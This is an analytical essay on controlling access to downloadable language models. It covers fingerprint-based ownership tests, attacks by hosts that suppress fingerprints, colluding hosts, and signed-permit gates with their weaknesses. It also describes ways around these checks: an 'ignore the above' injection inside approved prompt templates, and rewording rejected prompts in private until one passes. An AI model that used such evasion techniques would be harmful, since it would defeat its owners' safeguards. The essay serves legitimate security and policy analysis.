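
### The odds of getting caught

Suppose a host fails to report a share α of its queries, and testers send it n fingerprint questions. If each question independently has a chance α of going unreported, the chance of catching the host is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

A host that hides 5% of its queries has a 95% chance of passing one test. Its chance of passing 100 tests is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the testers catch it with a probability of about 99.4%. A host that hides only 1% escapes 37% of the time. With 1,024 fingerprints, Cheng and colleagues calculate that a host hiding more than about 1.4% has less than a one-in-a-million chance of escaping. (Their appendix uses α for the share that the host does report, and misprints the chance of escape as 1 − αⁿ instead of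 αⁿ.)

These odds depend on the tests being independent, and a host has a strong incentive to prevent that. It could report all queries from new customers and hide only those from customers it has known for years. The testers would then need old accounts as well.

A bigger problem is that all the fingerprints can fail for the same reason. If each had an independent 50% chance of failing, 100 tests would still catch the host that hides 5% of its queries 92% of the time. But if there is a 50% chance that the host has a trick that defeats every fingerprint, the testers would catch it at most about half the time, however many fingerprints they use.

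The owner would then need to require a much larger deposit. Suppose a host can save $1 million in fees by cheating. If the chance of getting caught is 99.4%, a deposit of slightly more than $1 million makes cheating unprofitable on average. If the chance is 5%, the deposit has to exceed $20 million, which would exclude most small companies.

### How many fingerprints can a model hold?

The owner needs many fingerprints because each works only once. A successful test shows the host the question and answer, which the host can then block.

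Cheng and colleagues trained fingerprints into Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-weight model. Each fingerprint paired a question, 16 tokens of ordinary text written by another model, with a random English word as the answer. Adding 1,024 fingerprints took about an hour on four modest graphics chips. Learning so many odd answers can make a model worse at other tasks, so the researchers repeatedly averaged its weights with the original ones. With this precaution, a model with about 1,000 fingerprints scored almost as well as the original on six standard tests.

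Hosts often fine-tune a model for their own customers, which can erase fingerprints by accident. To measure this, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the fingerprinted models on 50,000 ordinary instructions:

| Fingerprints added | Fingerprints left after fine-tuning | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

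Hosts also add their own instructions to customers' prompts, and these can disrupt fingerprints even without fine-tuning. When Cheng and colleagues told a version of Mistral 7B to answer like Shakespeare, it gave the secret answer to only 5% of the fingerprint questions. Training the fingerprints with 20 other such instructions raised this to 98%. The training didn't lower that version's test scores, but it lowered those of the basic Mistral 7B from 0.55 to 0.46.

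A later method chooses answers to which the original model assigns a low but not negligible probability, so learning them changes the model less. In a test by Oh and colleagues, about 4,000 of these fingerprints survived fine-tuning, compared with fewer than 100 random pairings. Cheng and colleagues report that the method has added 24,576 fingerprints to Llama 3.1 8B without making it noticeably worse.

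### Hosts that try to evade the tests

Ordinary fine-tuning is an easy test because the host isn't trying to remove the fingerprints. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) studied hosts that do try. Four of the five had also written the first OML paper a year earlier. They assume that the host has the weights and knows how the owner makes fingerprints, but doesn't know which ones are in its copy. The host wants to give customers good answers while failing the fingerprint tests, and it has no equally good model to use instead.

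They found four weaknesses:

- Many schemes look for an exact answer, so the host can steer the model away from its preferred wording.
- A model is usually far more confident about an answer it has memorised. The host can look for this confidence and interfere only with suspicious answers, which leaves most customers unaffected.
- Some fingerprint questions are strings of gibberish, and a small language model can recognise and refuse them.
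- Some schemes give many answers the same hidden statistical pattern. The host can learn the pattern from the model's other answers and suppress it.

Nasery and colleagues attacked ten fingerprinting schemes, including one of their own. Every fingerprint test failed in eight of them, and 94% and 65% of tests failed in the other two. The attacks mostly reduced the model's performance on ordinary tasks by less than 10%.

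The owner can do somewhat better by checking answers less rigidly. One scheme teaches the model about invented novels and their heroes. When the owner asked each question in four different ways, the attack on a Llama model succeeded only about 70% of the time. The experiments used fairly small chat models, with roughly one to eight billion weights, and didn't cover models that reason at length or use tools.

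*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that surviving ordinary fine-tuning is little evidence that a fingerprint will resist attack. Fine-tuning removed none of the fingerprints from three schemes, but attacks that didn't change the weights suppressed 90–100% of them.

If every copy has different fingerprints, two hosts could also compare their copies' answers and reply only when both agree. They would then never reveal a fingerprint, but each reply would take twice the computation.

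Cheng and colleagues respond by putting some fingerprints in many copies. Suppose that at most two hosts collude. The owner divides the copies into three groups, A, B and C, and for each group makes a fingerprint that goes in every copy except that group's. If the colluders' copies are in A and B, both contain the fingerprint missing from C. Because the two copies agree on that fingerprint's answer, the colluders give it, and the owner can rule out everyone in C. Repeating this with new groups eventually identifies the colluders.

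This works only if the colluders follow a simple rule, such as replying when they agree or taking a majority vote. Cheng and colleagues' defence against every possible strategy needs separate fingerprints for every possible set of colluders. With 1,000 copies and up to three colluders, there are more than 166 million sets, which would require far more fingerprints than any model could hold.

### Newer fingerprints

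Nasery and colleagues recommend natural questions, answers that don't stand out in the model's probabilities, looser matching of answers, and fingerprints that reveal nothing about each other. Several later schemes follow parts of this advice. *iSeal* (2025) assumes that a thief controls the whole process of running the model. It adds a secret kept outside the model and accepts answers similar to the expected one. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) uses questions with a limited choice of answers, so exact wording matters less.

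*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads the owner's signature across the meaning of many answers, so that losing a few doesn't destroy it. The signature survived fine-tuning, prompt changes, rounding or removing weights, and merging the model with others.

Other schemes use watermarks, which are slight preferences for certain tokens. At each step, a secret key marks part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, as "green", and the model learns to favour green tokens in one kind of text, such as French. In 400 tokens of unwatermarked French, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of about nine. If 150 are green, the text almost certainly came from the watermarked model.

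Such a strong preference can damage the writing. In *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) re-examined a scheme that Gloaguen and colleagues had published earlier that year. The watermarked model's accuracy on French tests fell only from 64% to 61%. But the perplexity of its French stories rose from 4.6 to 28.3, and their average quality score, as rated by another language model, fell from 7.8 to 3.7.

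Hwang and colleagues point out that an owner can combine many answers, so the preference for green tokens in each one can be much weaker. If 27% of tokens are green, a 400-token answer contains about 108 green tokens, too close to the 100 expected by chance to prove anything. But 10,000 tokens from many answers contain about 2,700, compared with 2,500 expected by chance, with a standard deviation of 43. Their method favours a green token only when the original model scores it almost as highly as its top choice. This produced better writing for the same strength of evidence.

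The watermark survived different sampling settings, fine-tuning, and rounding or removing weights, but Hwang and colleagues didn't test it against a host determined to suppress it. The scheme that best resisted Nasery and colleagues' attacks, with 65% of tests failing, was also a watermark, so watermarks look more promising than memorised answers.

Combining answers works well for detecting whether a service uses the model at all. It is less useful for catching a host that reports most of its queries, because only the unreported ones are evidence of cheating. If the host hides 5% of its queries, the testers need about 20 times as many questions.

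### Has anyone used the scheme?

Sentient has released the Dobby models, which it fine-tuned from Meta's Llama models to favour personal freedom and cryptocurrency. The page for *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B* says the model's community owns fingerprints for proving ownership and finding unauthorised use. The page for the earlier, smaller *Dobby-Mini-Leashed-Llama-3.1-8B* says the fingerprints are intended for the larger models to come.

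The 70-billion-weight Dobby model is an ordinary download under Meta's licence. Its page mentions no requirement to pay a deposit or report each query, and no case in which a fingerprint exposed a cheat. The page showed 87 downloads in the previous month, so there may have been few hosts to catch. Dobby is evidence that a company can release a fingerprinted model, but not that deposits and secret tests would make hosts pay.

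Sentient (2025) announced that 650,000 people had signed up for digital tokens that would later let them claim part of Dobby and its fingerprints. The fingerprints stop working once a host learns them, so it is hard to see how so many people could share them and keep them secret.

A simpler form of detection has worked at least once. In 2024 the makers of the model Llama3-V didn't acknowledge that they had built it from another team's open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. According to Nasery and colleagues, members of the public compared the models' answers, and the makers eventually withdrew Llama3-V. They lost their reputation rather than a deposit, and anyone could examine the model because they had published it.

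### Whom can a penalty deter?

A cloud company that rents out someone else's model is a good target for OML 1.0 because the company has to accept new customers, any of whom could be a tester, and has money and a reputation to lose.

Testers cannot query a model that someone runs privately, which Cheng and colleagues list among OML 1.0's weaknesses. This applies to a criminal working alone, but also to a hospital that runs the model only for its own doctors, the kind of customer OML was supposed to serve. The owner would have to trust the hospital's reports or negotiate a right to inspect its computers.

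If a host posts its weights online, the fingerprints may show whose copy it was, and the owner can keep the host's deposit, but anyone who has downloaded the model can still use it. In 2024 an anonymous user published miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be a private model that its developer had shared with early customers.

Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security", and it comes too late for dangerous uses. A deposit large enough to cover unpaid fees would also be tiny compared with the damage from a biological attack.

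OML 1.0 could still give the owner some control over the customers of honest hosts. In the version Oh and colleagues describe, the host sends each query to the platform before running the model. The platform could read the query and refuse a permit if the query looked dangerous, and an honest host would then turn the customer away. But the customer could look for a host that doesn't ask for permits.

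## Who would sign the inputs, and would the model still be open?

Suppose someone builds an access control that nobody can remove, so that every query needs a signature and enforcement doesn't depend on honest hosts. The owner still has to decide which queries to sign and keep signing for as long as people want to use the model.

### What does the signer see?

Whoever issues the permits might receive a request from a psychiatrist who wants a summary of a patient's notes. Another might come from a criminal who wants to adapt ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, to attack a hospital's servers.

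If the model's owner receives only hashes of the prompts, a psychiatrist's patient notes never leave the office. But the owner then sees only 64 hexadecimal digits per request, so it can't tell which requests to refuse. If the owner reads the prompts, it can refuse a criminal's request, but it also receives the patient notes, and a clinic willing to share those could have used an API.

Cheng and colleagues promise hospitals private local use and promise owners that models will enforce the owners' safety policies. Sending the owner only h(x) keeps the hospital's use private and local, but it doesn't ensure that the model enforces the owner's policies.

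A plain hash can also reveal the prompt. If a prompt is a form with 20 yes-or-no answers about a patient, the owner can hash all 1,048,576 versions in about a second and see which one matches. The user can prevent this by adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing it, and giving both to the gate. Cheng and colleagues allow for this by letting h be a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a message without revealing it.

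### Approving people instead of prompts

The owner could check who is asking and then sign any hash that person sends. The psychiatrist would prove that they work at a registered clinic, and their prompts would stay private. But a dishonest employee, or a thief with the clinic's login, could also get a permit for the ransomware prompt.

The owner's records might help, but only after the harm is done. If the police found the ransomware prompt and its random number on a computer, they could hash them and look up in the records whose login had obtained the permit. Tiwari similarly argues in *Policy-based Access to Powerful Models* that stored signatures would give auditors a reliable record of who used a model and when.

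Users may not have to reveal much about themselves. *Updatable Policy-Compliant Signatures* (2024) describes a system in which an authority gives people keys based on attributes such as nationality, department or age. The authority sets rules for who can sign messages for whom, and the public keys and signatures don't reveal the attributes. A virologist could use something similar to get virology answers without telling the model's owner where they work.

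### Rules for prompts that nobody reads

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a permit scheme, the user could send the hash along with a proof that they know a text that has that hash and obeys the owner's rule. The owner would check the proof and sign the hash without seeing the text.

With policy-based signatures, the owner no longer has to take part in each query. In *Policy-based signatures*, Bellare and Fuchsbauer (2014) describe an authority that gives each signer a key for a particular policy, p. The key can sign a message m only if the pair (p, m) belongs to an agreed set called the policy language. They had companies in mind, where an employee's key might sign orders of up to $10,000 in the company's name but nothing larger.

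Tiwari would use these signatures to control access to AI models. A model would answer a query q only if q satisfies the policy P, that is, if P(q) = 1. Users could run a downloaded model this way on their own machines, so their prompts would stay private and they wouldn't need a network.

A gate that nobody can remove could test P(q) directly, without a signature. Signatures become useful when different users are subject to different policies. For instance, Tiwari suggests that research laboratories could get less restricted access than other users.

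Signatures also let an outside authority set the rules. Tiwari thinks governments could use them to regulate model providers. A simple check on the provider's own server would require trusting everyone who runs it, because a rogue employee could bypass it. A compliance agency might also want to hide parts of its policy from the provider and the users.

The drawback is that anyone with a key can reword a rejected prompt in private, ten thousand times if necessary, until a version passes. An API provider might notice the repeated attempts and tighten the rule. With zero-knowledge proofs, users who know the rule can also practise in private, but the owner can change the rule the next day.

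### What can a rule express about text?

Both methods need a rule precise enough for a computer to check. Tiwari would write it as a Boolean circuit, a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT operations on the bits of the prompt. A circuit can easily check that a prompt has at most 4,000 characters or contains none of 500 banned words.

Banning the word "ransomware" would stop a careless criminal, but a more careful one would ask for "a program that encrypts every file and displays a payment address", or ask in Portuguese. The ban would also stop a hospital's security officer from asking how to recover from a ransomware attack.

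The owner could instead allow only approved wording, such as "Summarise these notes in 200 words", followed by the user's notes. But the user could write "ignore the above" in the notes and add a new request. Allowing only numbers or choices from a menu would prevent this. That could work for a model that checks bank payments for fraud, but it would remove most of the reason to use a language model.

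To judge meaning, the rule would need a classifier, a neural network trained to recognise harmful requests. A circuit can represent a classifier, but the circuit would be huge. A classifier with 100 million weights does roughly 100 million multiplications per token, so a proof about a 1,000-token prompt would have to cover about 100 billion multiplications. The classifier would also make mistakes, and users could search for those mistakes in private.

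A prompt doesn't always contain enough information to tell what the user intends. A programmer and an attacker can both write "find the security flaw in this code". Tiwari acknowledges that the range of policies people can implement may be limited, and planned to start by sorting candidate policies into achievable, probably achievable and unlikely.

The owner could also run a classifier in a TEE that reads each prompt, decides whether to sign it, and then deletes it. The clinic would have to trust the chip and the program. If the clinic trusted them, it could just as well send its prompts to a copy of the whole model running in the same kind of chip, and avoid paying for its own hardware.

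### Keeping the system running

Signing takes little computing power. If a million people each make 50 queries a day, the owner has to sign about 580 hashes a second, which one ordinary server can do. Running a classifier on those 50 million daily prompts would take far more computing power.

Protecting the signing key is harder. Anyone who steals it can make permits for any prompt, and every downloaded copy of the model will accept them. Changing the key protects only later releases. The attacks that Cheng and colleagues say a scheme must withstand include recovering the key through side channels, such as a computer's timing or power use. The owner could reduce the risk by splitting the key among five servers, so that a thief would have to break into at least three of them.

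Expiring keys would help less here than they do on websites. The owner could keep a master key offline and use it to approve a new signing key every month. But an offline gate has no reliable way to check the date, so someone who stole January's key could still use it in December.

An owner who signs every query can easily cut off a customer by refusing to sign. With policy-based signatures, customers sign for themselves, which would suit a ship or a rural clinic with no network. But the owner would find it hard to revoke a key, because the gate would need an up-to-date list of cancelled keys, and a customer who controls the machine could keep giving it an old one.

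With ordinary permits, someone offline can only repeat prompts they already have permits for. The owner could lend them a small device that signs 10,000 hashes and then stops. But the device would contain a signing key, and anyone who extracted it could sign without limit.

If the owner goes bankrupt or loses the signing key, nobody can get new permits. Customers might insist that a trustee hold a spare key and take over the signing. Publishing the key would also keep the model running, but criminals could then use it too.

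The owner may also refuse service over a price dispute or because of a government order like the one that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5.

AI agents pose a further problem because each task can need many permits. If each permit takes a tenth of a second, 400 permits add only 40 seconds. But if each request has an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing, there is a 33% chance that at least one of the 400 will fail, though retrying should usually work.

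A refusal partway through a task does more damage, because by step 300 the agent may have cancelled a customer's flight without yet booking the new one. If the owner reads the prompts, it also sees every file and email the agent opens. The owner could approve a temporary key that lets the user's machine sign the steps of one task, but the machine could then keep signing after the task was finished.

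### Would the model still be open?

A model that needs permits can't meet the best-known definition of open-source AI, even if its owner signs every request for free. The definition, from the Open Source Initiative, requires that people can use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". People must also be free to study, modify and share the system, and the same requirements apply to weights on their own.

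Developers who publish only a model's weights also fail to meet the definition, because it requires the training code and detailed information about the data. They could meet it by publishing more, but the owner of a signed model would have to stop requiring permits.

Casper and colleagues don't count encrypted models, or models locked to particular hardware, as open-weight releases in the traditional sense, because users can't run the full model independently. Cheng and colleagues compare their models to compiled software, which people can run without seeing how it works. They also describe the models as "independent of their creators", which is true of the downloaded file, but using it still depends on the creators.

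Tiered language models come closer to being open, because only the restricted abilities require a key.

The distinction has legal consequences in the European Union, which exempts open-source AI from some parts of its AI Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that amendments took effect on July 27, 2026. Under Article 2(12) of the amended text, shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act doesn't apply to AI systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its rules on prohibited practices or transparency.

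A separate exemption covers general-purpose models, which include large language models. Their developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. Developers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption excludes models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

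The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what qualifies as open source for this purpose. Several of the conditions bear on gated models:

| What the owner does | Compatible with the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Charges for use | No |
| Allows only research or non-commercial use | No |
| Keeps the weights secret | No |
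| Forbids modification | No |
| Verifies users' identity for security | Yes, if this doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country |
| Restricts uses that pose a significant risk to public safety | Yes, if the limits are proportionate and objective |
| Requires users' personal data | Only if strictly for security and without commercial gain |

An owner who charges for permits therefore can't use the exemption. An owner who gives them away and refuses only dangerous requests might meet the conditions on use, but probably still wouldn't qualify if the scheme hid the weights or prevented modification.

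The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission uses them to guide enforcement and has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026. Losing the exemption would mostly mean more paperwork, and the most powerful models don't qualify for it anyway. The Commission can also require a developer to recall a model from the market, which is practically impossible once people have downloaded ordinary open weights. Permits could make a recall easier because the owner could stop issuing them.

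### What could auditors and researchers still do?

In some ways, a model that requires signed inputs would be easier to test than one behind an API. The owner couldn't change a downloaded copy between tests. If the owner saw only hashes of the inputs, it also couldn't recognise test questions and block them. Testers could publish their prompts and permits so that anyone with the same version of the model could check the results.

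But the owner could still stop signing for testers it disliked. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of open-weight models already use legal terms or technical obstacles to hinder good-faith safety testing. A permit requirement would give these developers another way to hinder it.

Testers also couldn't fine-tune the model, remove parts of it or change its activations. Casper and colleagues consider these tests necessary to learn what people could do by tampering with an open model. A perfect lock would prevent tampering and make the tests less important, but testers would have to attack the lock to find out whether it was perfect.

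Researchers who study how models work would lose the most, since they need to read the weights. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. The owner of a locked model could give selected researchers the original weights, but the owner would then be choosing who examines its model.

### The case for gated models

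The best argument for gated models is that if permits let developers earn money from each use, they might publish models they would otherwise keep on their own servers. Cheng and colleagues also warn that closed services can lead to monopolies.

El Feghali and colleagues focus on dangerous skills. If a developer removes or suppresses such a skill before release, everyone loses it because a few people might misuse it. Graded access would keep the skill available to authorised users, and the developer would need to publish and maintain only one set of weights.

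### Central control and free rivals

Others value open models because nobody controls them centrally. Casper and colleagues, who want a mixture of open and closed models, say this freedom lets more people do research and spreads power more widely. They warn that publishing the weights of some models could enable serious misuse, and that keeping others closed could concentrate a great deal of power. A permit scheme would let many people run AI on their own computers, but one company could switch it off.

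A gate also offers little protection once people can get the same capability elsewhere. Since anyone can download GLM 5.3, gating another model's ability to write attacks on Firefox would inconvenience honest security researchers and do little to stop criminals.

A gate on a frontier model might still restrict access to a new skill for about four months, which is Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag behind the frontier. That could help if software companies used the time to fix flaws before criminals had the same tool. It would probably help less against biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences usually take longer to prepare.

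A rival model might not need to have learned the skill. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which a model that knew little about biological threats could answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. But Casper and colleagues note that nobody seems to have compared such a model with a properly trained one on complex real-world tasks, so it may be a poor substitute for an expert model.

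Competition also limits what an owner can charge. Customers who can cheaply rent an open model such as DeepSeek's v4 flash would have little reason to buy permits for a model of similar quality, especially if they also had to supply the hardware.

### Gates as a temporary measure

Casper and colleagues give access control a small role among the safeguards for open models. They discuss five kinds: choosing safer training data, training models to resist tampering, testing the effects of tampering, releasing models in stages and tracing them after release. They treat hardware locks and encryption as possible steps in a staged release, in which a developer watches how people use a model before publishing its weights.

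They expect hardware locks and homomorphic encryption to be useful only in niche applications, if at all. Hardware locks need specialised equipment that smaller developers may not be able to afford, and current homomorphic encryption tools can handle only models with tens of millions of weights.

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found no mention of releasing the model in stages, although some developers may have done so without reporting it. The documentation for six of the families did mention choosing training data for safety.

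A temporary gate would avoid several of the problems with a permanent one. If the owner plans to publish ungated weights after a six-month trial, a stolen signing key only brings the release forward, and customers don't have to rely on the owner for years. But the trial might show that the model is too dangerous to publish. A developer who ran the trial through an API could then withdraw the model, while the owner of a gated model would already have given everyone a copy and would need the gate to hold permanently.
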